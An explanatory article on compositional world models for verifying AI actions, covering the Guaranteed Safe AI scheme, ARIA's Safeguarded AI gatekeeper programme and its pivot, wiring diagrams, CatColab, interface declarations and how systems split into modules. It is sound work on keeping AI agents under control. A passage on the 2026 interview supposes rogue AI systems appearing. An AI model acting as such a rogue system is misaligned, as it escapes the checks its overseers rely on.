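# Compositional world models built from separately auditable modules

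## What is proposed, and what problem should it solve?

A compositional world model is a formal description of part of the world, assembled from smaller descriptions called modules. Each module covers one process, such as the spread of an infection or the load on a power line, and a person can read and test it without the rest of the model. Modules connect through interfaces, which are declared lists of the quantities by which one module affects another. Some AI safety researchers want to use such models to check what an advanced AI system would do before anyone lets it act. They expect AI systems to write most of each model, which would make it far too long for any one person to read, so they propose splitting it into modules that different people can audit separately.

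### The world model, the safety specification and the verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of safety schemes with three components. The world model predicts how an AI system's actions will affect the relevant part of the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which predicted outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

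Suppose an AI system controls the boiler and valves in a block of flats and tries to keep the gas bill down. The safety specification might require that the chance of any flat spending more than an hour below 16 °C this winter be at most one in a thousand. The AI outputs a series of valve settings, and predicting room temperatures from them requires a description of how the boiler heats the water, how fast the walls lose heat and what the weather might do. This description is the world model. The verifier uses this model and the AI's control program to work out whether the limit holds. At best the result is a formal proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound which converges as computing time grows.

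Proponents want a world model because without one a verifier can check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. That is enough for a rule like "never shut more than two valves at once", but checking a rule about how cold a bedroom gets requires a model of the building. Testing the AI system directly can reveal real faults, but testers can always miss some, and test conditions may differ from those of use.

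The guarantee is about the model, so it applies to the building only as far as the model is right. If the modellers assumed that windows stay shut in January, the verifier may certify a control program that leaves flats freezing once a tenant opens a window, even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

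They also give a simple formula for the dependence. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, whatever happened before, then we can have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in a policy proven safe over n steps. In the block of flats, a ninety-day winter has 2,160 hourly steps. With the same proof, the formula gives 99.8 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 12 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't establish ε, so whoever tests and reviews the model has to supply it from evidence about the model.

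### Why AI would write the model, and who could read it

Engineers and scientists already write world models by hand for things such as aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues think this gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions, but they doubt it will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. One of their suggestions for those cases is to have large language models write the world model as probabilistic programs, which are code that describes processes involving chance. AI would then do most of the work, and people might still be able to read the result, since language models learned to program from code that people wrote. They think the main difficulty is getting such a model to predict accurately.

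In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme of that name, Ammann claims that AI agents now write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is slightly more modest. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated two to seventeen weeks. In either case, software is now written faster than it can be checked, and Ammann wants infrastructure for formal models and proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

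If one AI system writes the world model and people accept it because another AI system has read and approved it, their safety depends on the second system, but the scheme was meant to avoid taking an AI system's word for anything important. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan of the same programme, treats the world model as the root of trust for everything built on it and concludes that teams of humans must audit it.

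### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as "davidad", sketched this arrangement in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His proposal separates learning a world model from using it to plan, and both of these from acting in real time. AI services he calls modellers would write "compositional, hierarchical world models" from scientific data and human ideas. Human work would shrink to "something more like code review", the practice in which programmers read each other's changes before accepting them. A version-control system would record every edit to every piece of the model, which people had reviewed it, and where reviewers defer to one another or have agreed to disagree.

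The plan has always been for a group of people, rather than any one person, to understand the whole model. One of its founding hypotheses is that a good enough world model can exist which "a collection of humans" fully understands, in the sense in which humanity understands its existing science, even though no single scientist understands all of it. By 2023 Dalrymple had become more specific about what each person would review. People would build the model up through small patches, each of which one expert in the relevant field could understand completely. He thought the whole effort would rank among humanity's most significant science projects but be cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

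A commenter on the 2022 post questioned whether people can review formal specifications, arguing that humans judge formal statements poorly even at a few hundred lines. davidad gave three reasons for hope. The best formal descriptions might be surprisingly short. AI assistants might help with the review, though he warned that reading a language model's summary cannot replace understanding the formal text. He also pointed out that Google has several billion lines of code, that at least three people have reviewed every line, and that the code is highly reliable.

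The Google comparison is the most concrete of these. It shows that an organisation can divide up the review of a text too long for any one person to read, but it is weaker evidence that review alone makes the assembled whole correct, because Google's code also runs constantly and users notice when it breaks. A world model meant to rule out rare disasters gets no such correction, or gets it too late.

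The 2022 plan also assigned some modellers to find courses of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. This would check the assembled model, in addition to the reviews of individual edits. If any of the plan's main hypotheses failed, davidad expected the failure to show before deployment, so that the project would fail without doing harm. But if a model's parts all passed review while the whole predicted wrongly, the failure could go unnoticed until after deployment.

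### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if successfully built.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit. Assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the implementation of the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made. |
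| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the field have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| 5 | No model at all. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

A probabilistic causal model describes which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. A sound abstraction, at Level 4, is a less detailed description that still allows for everything the detailed system can do.

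Dalrymple and colleagues place world models that language models write as probabilistic programs at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how extensively they are audited. An AI-written model therefore reaches Level 3 once experts have audited it, even if its code doesn't change. Most of the hopes for modular review concern that level.

The definition leaves open what a full audit of an assembled model includes. If forty specialists each read one module and together read every line, one could fairly call that a full audit, even though nobody has checked a prediction that depends on several modules at once.

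The paper also uses modularity at Level 4 to save computation. Approximate models could nest inside one another, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The ranking of safety specifications, which runs from 0 to 7, includes a level for specifications that AI composes from parts, each audited by humans. One system can also combine models of different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. For the people, the paper suggests an imprecise model, which gives a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. The verifier must then check the specification against every behaviour in the set. In the block of flats, this would mean listing everything a tenant might do with a window, without guessing how often.

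### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government. His £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, is the idea's largest test bed. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Modules from different fields were to fit together. His examples were a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid and a vaccine project that changes the course of an epidemic. Code review is again used as an analogy, this time for structured discussions in which people and AI systems would go over a model's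 components.

The programme's supporters also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only within systems that provide quantitative safety guarantees. They thought this might be possible if the programme could show that such systems were feasible within about fifteen years and economically valuable in the meantime.

By April 2025 the applications strand had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals opened the machine-learning strand, with a main award of £18 million planned for a single non-profit organisation. ARIA never made that award. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more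 capable than he had expected. He now thought that most of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would arrive without it, and that he would probably have picked no winner. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the strand as cancelled.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved the programme's applied focus to cybersecurity. Its stated reason, on the programme page *Safeguarded AI*, is that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

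In her thesis of May 2026, she moves the £18 million into tools and judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA issued its *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals later in May, and is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

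The change has mixed implications for modular world models. The tools still include a common framework for combining models of different kinds, and Ammann makes human review more important than before. She argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these. But the first demonstrations will concern software and hardware, whose designers can define the interfaces exactly. Success there would be little evidence that the approach works for a module for an epidemic or an economy. Ammann does list epidemiology and macroeconomics as a later frontier, but she expects that the aim of verification in such fields may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which would not rule out modules that agree with one another but are wrong about the world.

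Dalrymple's own view has moved further. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he dropped the assumption that the major powers would coordinate on a safe method. He expected rogue AI systems to appear, and wanted the tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to each other and defend against the rogue ones. He remained optimistic about the modelling itself. A several-hundred-page theory of how to combine models across scales was due in September, and he expected some useful tools by the end of 2027, though there was nothing to try out at the time.

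The host, Nathan Labenz, raised the layman's worry that checking an AI's actions against a world model seems only to move the uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple answered that good scientific theories are short. Proofs about a complicated design may be too hard for any human to follow, but they would rest on scientific assumptions that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit with AI help. The model would have to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below one per cent", but it would not have to forecast everything.

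This argument works well for laws of nature but less well for particular facts. Dalrymple and colleagues had themselves noted that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on the state of human cells, which physics alone does not supply. A model of one country's power grid also contains many facts that no theory can state more briefly, and people have to check those too.

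### The two questions that decide the matter

Every version of the plan relies on people or programs checking the model one piece at a time. Whether this is enough depends on whether errors in one piece spread to others and whether the checks miss interactions between pieces.

Reviewers will pass some modules that are slightly wrong. In the block of flats, the module for the pipes might overstate the water temperature on the top floor by two degrees. If this shifts the predicted room temperature by half a degree, the owner can allow for it with a small safety margin, and careful reviews of single modules give some assurance about the whole model. But if other modules enlarge the error, knowing that every module is nearly right gives very little assurance about the final prediction.

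An assembled model can miss an interaction even when each of its modules is accurate. Suppose tenants in cold flats plug in electric heaters. A heating engineer has checked the room-temperature module and found it accurate, and an electrician has found the wiring module accurate for the loads it lists. But neither interface includes heaters that tenants plug in because a bedroom is at 17 °C, so the assembled model predicts that the power will stay on, and in the real building the fuses blow. Someone who looked at the two modules together might have noticed the omission. However, a hundred modules make 4,950 pairs, not counting effects that need three modules at once, and a reviewer who had to consider them all would have to read the whole model.

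## What are the modules and interfaces made of?

A module has a state, inputs, outputs and an update rule. The state is whatever the module keeps track of from one moment to the next. In the room-temperature module from the block of flats, it is the temperature of a bedroom. The inputs are quantities that come from elsewhere, here the temperature of the water in the radiator and of the air outside. The outputs are the quantities that other modules may read. The update rule works out the next state from the present state and the inputs. If x is the room temperature, w the water temperature and o the outdoor temperature, an hourly rule might be

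next x = x + 0.05 (w − x) + 0.1 (o − x)

If the room is at 17 °C, the radiator at 50 °C and the outside air at 2 °C, the room gains 1.65 degrees from the radiator and loses 1.5 through the walls over the next hour, so the module predicts 17.15 °C. A heating engineer can check the two coefficients against measurements without knowing anything about the boiler.

*Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014) gives the definition in general form. Its modules, called open dynamical systems, each consist of a state space (the set of all possible states), an input space, an output space and two functions. The update function u takes the present state x and the input i and gives the change of state. The readout function r takes only the state and gives the output.

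next x = u(x, i), output = r(x)

Strictly, u gives a rate of change in the work of Vagner and his co-authors, as in a differential equation. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (Libkind, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) uses one formula and lets the modeller choose whether u means the next state or the rate of change.

A module's output depends only on its state, so the module can produce it before receiving any input. Modellers can therefore connect modules in a loop without each one waiting for another's output.

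A module's interface consists of its inputs and outputs. Its state and update rule stay inside the module, so an engineer can replace a crude description of the walls with a better one without changing the other modules, as long as the interface stays the same.

### Updates that involve chance or ignorance

The bedroom rule gives exactly one next state. In a probabilistic module, u(x, i) assigns a probability to each possible next state. *An Algebra of Resource Sharing Machines* (Libkind, 2020) also covers modules in which u(x, i) is a set of possible next states without probabilities. An imprecise module can give a set of probability distributions, for instance when we know only that the chance of an open window is between 5 and 30 per cent.

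*Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) switches from random modules to set-valued ones by replacing the construction that turns a set of states into the set of possible answers about the next state, leaving the rest of the definition almost unchanged. The paper allows chance inside the modules but not in the connections between them, so a sensor cable that sometimes drops a reading would have to be modeled as a separate module.

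Unknowns without probabilities cause a problem when two modules depend on the same one. Suppose the room-temperature module and a module for damp both depend on whether the tenant opens the window. If each module separately allows for "open or shut", the joined model includes cases in which the window is open in one module and shut in the other. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) solves this by giving every such unknown a name, so that both modules refer to the same choice.

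Giving one unknown two names adds impossible cases to the model, which may stop the verifier from proving something true but won't make it accept something unsafe. Using the same name for two different unknowns is much worse because it removes real cases. If two authors both write "window" and mean windows in different flats, the joined model rules out one being open while the other is shut. *Compositional imprecise probability* therefore keeps track of the names when programs are combined. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) builds this into a programming language in which a program's type lists the unknowns it depends on, and a tagging command renames them when the same program is used more than once. The names also help to explain bad results. In the paper's example of a robot that may move forwards or backwards, the worst score occurs when the robot is most likely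 to go forwards on its first move and to stay put on its second.

### Four ways of joining modules

The simplest way to join two modules is in parallel, with no connection between them. The joined state is the pair of states, and each half follows its own rule. If the second module has state y, input j and update function v, then

next (x, y) = (u(x, i), v(y, j))

If both modules involve chance, the joined model also needs a probability for each pair of next states, usually the product of the two modules' separate probabilities.

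When modules are connected in series, the output of one becomes the input of another. For example, the boiler module supplies the water temperature to the bedroom module.

next (x, y) = (u(x, i), v(y, r(x)))

A feedback loop sends a module's output back into one of its own inputs, directly or by way of other modules. The direct version is

next x = u(x, i, r(x))

Vagner and his co-authors illustrate a longer loop with a textbook problem about two tanks of salt water. The first holds 30 gallons and the second 20. Brine flows into both from outside, each tank feeds the other, and the second also drains away. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the ounces of salt in the tanks, the flow rates in the example give

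rate of change of Q₁ = 1.5 + 0.075 Q₂ − 0.1 Q₁

rate of change of Q₂ = 3 + 0.1 Q₁ − 0.2 Q₂

The tanks settle at 42 and 36 ounces of salt. If the second tank sent back fresh water, the first would settle at only 15. Anyone can check the first tank's equation from the tank's size and the flow in its pipes, but finding the 42 requires solving both tanks' equations together.

Modules can also share a variable without sending anything to each other. Two modules describe influences on the same quantity z, and the joined model adds those influences.

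rate of change of z = f(z) + g(z)

In Libkind's example, one module describes how rabbits and foxes multiply and another describes how they die. Both modules change the same rabbit population, so their effects add, and its rate of change is βr − γfr, where r and f are the numbers of rabbits and foxes, β is the rabbits' birth rate and γ is the rate at which foxes catch them. Doing the same for foxes completes the standard predator–prey equations. Libkind compares sharing a variable to talking in a room, where everyone hears and disturbs the same air, and compares wiring an output to an input with passing notes.

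Shared variables are harder for an auditor to follow than wires. A wire carries a value that one module determines and another reads, whereas every module connected to a shared variable contributes to its value. A module for births, for example, describes births correctly but predicts endless population growth unless another module accounts for deaths.

Sharing can even leave the joined model in a state that has no next state. Libkind joins a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 to one that cycles through 0, 1, 2, and requires their values to be both odd or both even at every step. When both are at 2, the first has to go to 3 and the second to 0, which the condition forbids, so the joined model cannot continue. If a verifier only checks whether every predicted behaviour is acceptable, a model that predicts no behaviour will pass, so someone also has to check that the assembled model always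 has a next state.

### Wiring diagrams

Modellers draw such arrangements as wiring diagrams, which resemble the block diagrams engineers have long used. Each module is a box, its inputs and outputs are ports on the edge, and wires show which ports are connected. Vagner and his co-authors add an outer box with its own ports around the whole diagram. The assembled model can then be used as a box in a larger diagram, so a model of one flat can become part of a model of the building, which can become part of a model of the street. In their version, wires pass on values instantly, so a pipe that takes ten minutes to carry hot water to the top floor needs its own box.

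A diagram shows only how the boxes connect, so one can change either the connections or the contents of the boxes without changing the other. Libkind and her co-authors do both with a model of an epidemic in three cities. Each city's module divides its people into susceptible, infected and recovered. When they use modules with quarantine in the same diagram, the peak number of infections falls in every city. When they keep the modules but redraw the diagram so that infected travellers reach the third city directly from the first instead of through the second, the third city's epidemic peaks earlier. When they cut off the third city, its infections stay at zero.

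The last result follows from the diagram alone, because a city with no incoming wire cannot catch anything from the others, whatever equations the modules contain. A reviewer can therefore rule out many influences in the model without looking inside any module. This is one of the best arguments for modular review, but the reviewer's conclusions hold for the real world only if the diagram has a wire for every real influence. In the block of flats, if the diagram had no wire from cold bedrooms to the electrical load, a reviewer would have wrongly concluded that the heating cannot blow the fuses.

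### Why category theory?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how things combine. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and when three arrows follow one another, it doesn't matter which pair is combined first. In the theory of wiring diagrams, the objects are interfaces and the arrows are ways of wiring boxes together. Because a wiring can take several boxes at once, mathematicians use a variant of a category called an operad, whose arrows can start from several objects. Libkind explains it with Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a sentence. The sentence with its blanks is like a wiring diagram, and the kind of word each blank requires, such as a noun or a verb, is like the interface of a box.

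Category theory becomes useful when modules come in different mathematical forms. Epidemiologists may describe an infection with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places such as "infected" and "recovered", while engineers describe a power line with differential equations. These two models cannot be joined directly, but it may be possible to translate both into a common form. A good translation must give the same model whether the modules are joined before or after translation. A translation between categories with this property is called a functor.

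Libkind and her co-authors prove the property for Euler's method, the simplest way to run a continuous model on a computer. The method replaces a rate of change v(x) with small jumps, next x = x + h v(x), where h is the length of the time step. If all modules use the same h, the modeller gets the same result by converting them to jumps before or after joining them. They add that many standard numerical methods lack this property. With those methods, testing a module's simulation alone doesn't test exactly the calculation that runs in the assembled model.

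The same paper also builds a land ecosystem and a river ecosystem that share a population of hawks. Assembling each half first and then joining them gives the same model as joining all the small modules at once. A team can therefore review the river model as a unit and know that the larger model contains exactly what they reviewed.

*Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) points out that the modules and the diagram determine the assembled model uniquely. This removes the need for improvised code to pass values between programs, a common source of mistakes in engineering software. However, the wires in the diagram may still not correspond to anything in the building.

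### ARIA's search for a common language

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has looked for a language for such models since its early days. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) judged that Modelica and DTDL, two existing languages for digital twins (computer replicas of physical systems), were inadequate. He complained that neither could express probabilistic models or track their versions, let alone hold proofs that a neural network controls a physical system safely.

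The world model needs a special language even though language models already write ordinary code well. General-purpose code and spreadsheets place too few constraints on a model, according to *changing the frame*, an essay by the software research lab Ink & Switch. The meaning of "temperature" or "infection" exists mostly in the heads of the people who wrote the model, and once more than one person is involved, people need disciplined habits to use it safely. The essay's comic example is Excel, which is notorious for turning users' entries into dates.

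Ammann now describes the goal as a "meta-ontology", a common base in which modellers can define, combine and refine the languages of their own fields. It has to support differential equations, Petri nets and systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It also has to allow for infinitely many states, and for uncertainty with and without probabilities. She is betting that category theory can supply this base because all these formalisms are some sort of diagram, made of objects related under specific rules. She compares the most ambitious version of the project to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common foundation and led to the query language SQL.

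The programme does not yet have one simple structure to build on, as Codd had with the table. Its theory teams are still pursuing several candidates, including Petri nets, string diagrams and event structures. Ammann's programme page lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. The programme aims to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

### CatColab

The most usable tool so far is CatColab, a browser-based editor from the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory. Users first choose what CatColab calls a logic, such as Petri nets or causal diagrams, then build a model in it by declaring the model's parts. Several people can edit a model together.

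Users have only recently been able to join models in CatColab. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), a January blog post about an earlier release, presented a command that imports an existing model and ties its variables to those of a larger one. The demonstration imports a small predator-prey module twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. The result is a food chain in which rabbits are the prey in the first copy and the predator in the second. In March, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) extended this to Petri nets, with an example in which the user adds vaccination to a standard epidemic model. That version also began to show users the equations their diagrams generate. By June, when Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) appeared, every logic in the tool could join models by shared variables, and an automatic drawing showed which variables were tied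 together across modules.

The equations and the drawing save an auditor from having to work both out by hand. But the examples are tiny, and each joins modules written in the same logic. The project's home page, Topos Institute's *CatColab*, lists combining models from different logics as a future feature. A world model that includes both an epidemic and a power grid would need this feature.

In July, Cuffaro (2026) presented a harder case in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*. He wants to bring physical simulations into CatColab, and his target is a model of water and vegetation on dry land. One module describes surface water w and the other plant biomass n, and they share both variables. The mathematics for this kind of model is unfinished, so CatColab stores the model without checking that its parts fit together.

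Such a check would also miss a possible error in his example. Plants take up water at the rate w n², so this term has a minus sign in the water module and a plus sign in the plant module. If somebody corrects the term in only one module, the joined model will have plants growing on water that was never removed from the ground. The check would miss this because both modules still share w and n, and every connection still fits.

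In his March talk *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) said that building a formal categorical model is useful but complex. He also asked what people mean when they claim that such models "make assumptions explicit".

### What an interface has to declare

An interface must contain, among other things, the information a stranger needs to connect the module correctly. The theory alone requires little. In the formulation by Libkind and her co-authors, every wire carries a real number, so a port in degrees Celsius can be connected to one in Fahrenheit. An interface that people can audit has to include more information, as the example of a hospital's backup generator shows.

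| Declaration | In the generator module | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Input: the hospital's electrical load. Output: whether the generator can carry it. | One author's "load" includes the laundry and another's does not. |
| Units | Kilowatts | Another module supplies megawatts, and the load looks a thousand times too small. |
| Time scale | One step per day | Somebody reads a failure rate per day as a rate per hour. |
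| Valid range | Loads up to 800 kW | The module gives an answer for a load at which nobody has tested the generator. |
| Uncertainty | A probability of failure, with the names of any unknowns that have no probability | The joined model treats a guess as a measurement. |
| What stays unchanged | Running the generator does not alter the grid supply. | A missing effect could mean "none" or "nobody thought of it". |

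Software can check variables and units if authors declare them in a fixed format. It can also stop a simulation that leaves the valid range. Contracts turn these ranges into assumptions and guarantees that one can use to prove properties of the assembled model.

The last row takes the author the most work. A module normally lists what it affects, and everything else counts as unaffected by default. In the block of flats, the room-temperature module didn't mention the electrical load, and nobody could tell from this whether its author had ruled out plug-in heaters or never considered them. An author can't list everything that a bedroom doesn't affect, but she can say whether it affects each variable that other modules use, which gives the reviewer a definite claim to dispute. In CatColab v0.5, users make one such choice when they simulate a Petri net, by setting whether the total amount of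 material stays constant.

The record should also include who made each assumption. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) warns that people who edit a model together may assume different things without noticing.

### A hospital with two power supplies

The hospital normally takes its electricity from the grid and keeps the generator in reserve. Its world model contains a grid-supply module and a backup-generator module. Each module has two possible states on a given day: its source can carry the hospital's load, or it has failed.

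The grid-supply module and the backup-generator module each give a 1 per cent chance of failure per day. Different specialists have reviewed the two modules, and both figures are correct. Long records of the local grid confirm the first, and the generator's test runs confirm the second.

The hospital loses all power on a day when both sources have failed. To find out how often this happens, the modeller joins the two modules in parallel as if they were independent, and multiplies their probabilities:

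chance of total power loss = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The assembled model predicts total power loss on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

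## Can the world be divided into modules?

A heating engineer's check of the bedroom module is useful only if real bedrooms respond mainly to the quantities in the module's interface. Modular review therefore depends on how strongly the parts of the world affect each other. The classic reason for optimism comes from the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon.

### Nearly decomposable systems

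In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems are often hierarchies, made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. He explained why with the example of two watchmakers who are often interrupted by phone calls. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses little work at each interruption. The other's unfinished watch falls apart every time, so he hardly ever completes one. Simon thought evolution favours systems with stable intermediate parts for much the same reason.

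Such systems tend to be what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning interactions within a part are much stronger and faster than those between parts. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later passage in which he and Mie Augier give the examples of molecules made of atoms and organisms made of organs and cells.

According to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, his worked example is heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. The same reasoning applies to the block of flats. Suppose a temperature gap between two rooms of one flat shrinks by 40 per cent an hour, and a gap between two flats by 1 per cent an hour. If both gaps start at 4 degrees, after six hours the rooms differ by only 0.2 degrees and the flats still differ by 3.8. So we can ignore the flat next door when forecasting a single afternoon. For a longer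 forecast we need its average temperature, but not each room's.

This justifies studying one part at a time over short periods and summarising the other parts by a few totals or averages over long ones, but it doesn't justify ignoring weak links. After two weeks the gap between the flats has narrowed to 0.14 degrees, almost entirely because of the weak link. Simon defined complex systems as ones in which it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole", even for someone who knows the parts and their laws.

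A link between modules can also be weak most of the time but strong in the conditions that matter for safety. Bedroom temperature has almost no effect on the wiring until the tenants get cold enough to plug in heaters. Someone who measured the link in October would call the building nearly decomposable, but the safety specification has to hold in January, when the heaters are on.

According to the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon also warned that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, because we couldn't keep track of all the interactions between their parts. The systems we understand are mostly modular, but that may partly reflect our own limits, so it is only modest evidence about the systems we don't understand.

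### Engineered systems and the rest

Engineers deliberately keep the links between parts weak. For example, a kettle maker and a power company agree on a voltage and a plug, and neither needs to know much more about the other. A modeller can copy that interface into the model, and in the real world a fuse or an inspector may stop violations of it. Engineers don't always manage to keep links weak, though. Konrad Hinsen argues on his blog that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it.

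Cells have compartments, but thousands of kinds of molecule share the same fluid, and no designer decided which of them may react. Biologists have to discover the interfaces before anyone can list all of a module's inputs, and they haven't finished. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unknown.

The firms and households in an economy look like modules, but prices connect almost all of them. People also change their behaviour in response to the system being modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a traffic module that was accurate before the cars arrived could be wrong a year later.

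### Finding modules in an existing model

Sometimes a developer already has one large model and wants to split it into modules. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, work out when this is possible. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded part of the research.

They represent a world model as a transducer, a machine that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs and keeps a hidden memory. At each step it takes the present input x and memory r, and chooses an output y and a next memory r′ with probability

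P(y, r′ | x, r)

This is close to the probabilistic modules described earlier, except that the output can depend on the present input. The definition is very general, since Boyd and colleagues prove that a transducer can reproduce any input–output behaviour in which past outputs don't depend on future inputs.

Joining two transducers multiplies their numbers of memory states together. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a transducer that tracks a robot's east–west position needs 100 states, and so does one that tracks its north–south position, but a single transducer that tracks both needs 10,000. Splitting a model can therefore greatly reduce both the computation it needs and the amount an auditor has to read.

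The method looks for groups of outputs and memory that it can separate from the rest. It uses a score called intransducibility, based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

score = sum over all times t of I(future memory and outputs ; past | present memory, present and future inputs)

The score is zero exactly when the group works as a transducer driven by the remaining signals. In that case, the group's present memory already contains everything from the past that helps predict its future. For the group to be separated as a module, the remaining signals must also be able to run without its memory. The algorithm finds one of the smallest groups that meets both conditions, removes it as a module, and repeats until nothing more can be separated.

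Boyd and colleagues illustrate the steps with a solar-powered Mars rover. The model has seven signals, including motor commands, camera images and battery voltage. Its memory covers position, weather, battery charge and internal temperature.

1. Camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the algorithm removes images and position as a navigation module.
2. It can't remove the battery alone, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. Nor can it remove the temperature alone, because the heater needs power. Together they pass the tests, and become one module.
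3. Sunlight and outside temperature depend only on the weather, so they form another module. The motor and heater commands are left over as the source of inputs.

The example also shows what could go wrong with real data. Boyd and colleagues mention that the rover's components may stop working properly if it gets too cold. A rover with frozen motors can't move when commanded to, so navigation does depend on temperature. If all the data had come from a rover that was working properly, the method would probably still have separated navigation from temperature.

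The paper's second test is for cases where the memory is hidden, and it uses only the visible signals. It checks whether past outputs help predict future inputs better than past inputs alone. If they do, the supposed inputs can't fully explain the outputs. In the block of flats, tenants who read the forecast turn up the heating before a cold spell. Heating then helps predict the weather, so it fails the test as a mere response to weather unless the forecast is among the signals.

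The paper proves theorems and works through examples but doesn't test the method on a trained model. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the scores require probabilities over long histories, which may be impossible to compute in practice. The result may not be unique, so two teams could divide the same model differently. The theory also assumes that the rules never change and that no module feeds back into an earlier one.

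Feedback seems to me the most serious of these restrictions for the models that safety researchers want. In the rover, the battery and the temperature influence each other, so the algorithm has to put them in one module. An economy contains so many such loops that a method of this kind might return most of it as a single module. The proofs also don't directly cover Simon's case. They require a score of exactly zero, but a nearly decomposable system has small links everywhere, so its scores would be small but not zero. According to the paper, the modules can be learned separately only if the independence is genuine, and "merely approximate separation" is not enough.

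### Coarse modules in place of fine ones

Even a well-divided model may contain far more detail than a particular question needs. One can then replace a detailed module or a group of modules with a single simpler one.

Boyd and colleagues describe two ways to shrink a modular world model without any loss. If a module influences nothing we care about, we can drop it. If we already know a module's outputs, we can treat them as given and ignore how they were produced. On a sunny Martian day, when the only aim is to reach a certain place, their rover model shrinks to navigation alone. At night the rover stands still and has to stay warm, so we can drop navigation but must keep the other modules, including power, because the heater can drain a battery that won't recharge until dawn.

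Most simplifications do lose something, and a safety proof needs to know in which direction. The sound abstractions that Dalrymple and colleagues want for the highest-ranked models err on the side of allowing too much. Leaving probabilities aside, let a(x) be the coarse description of a detailed state x. The coarse module is sound if it meets this condition:

whenever x can change to x′, a(x) can change to a(x′)

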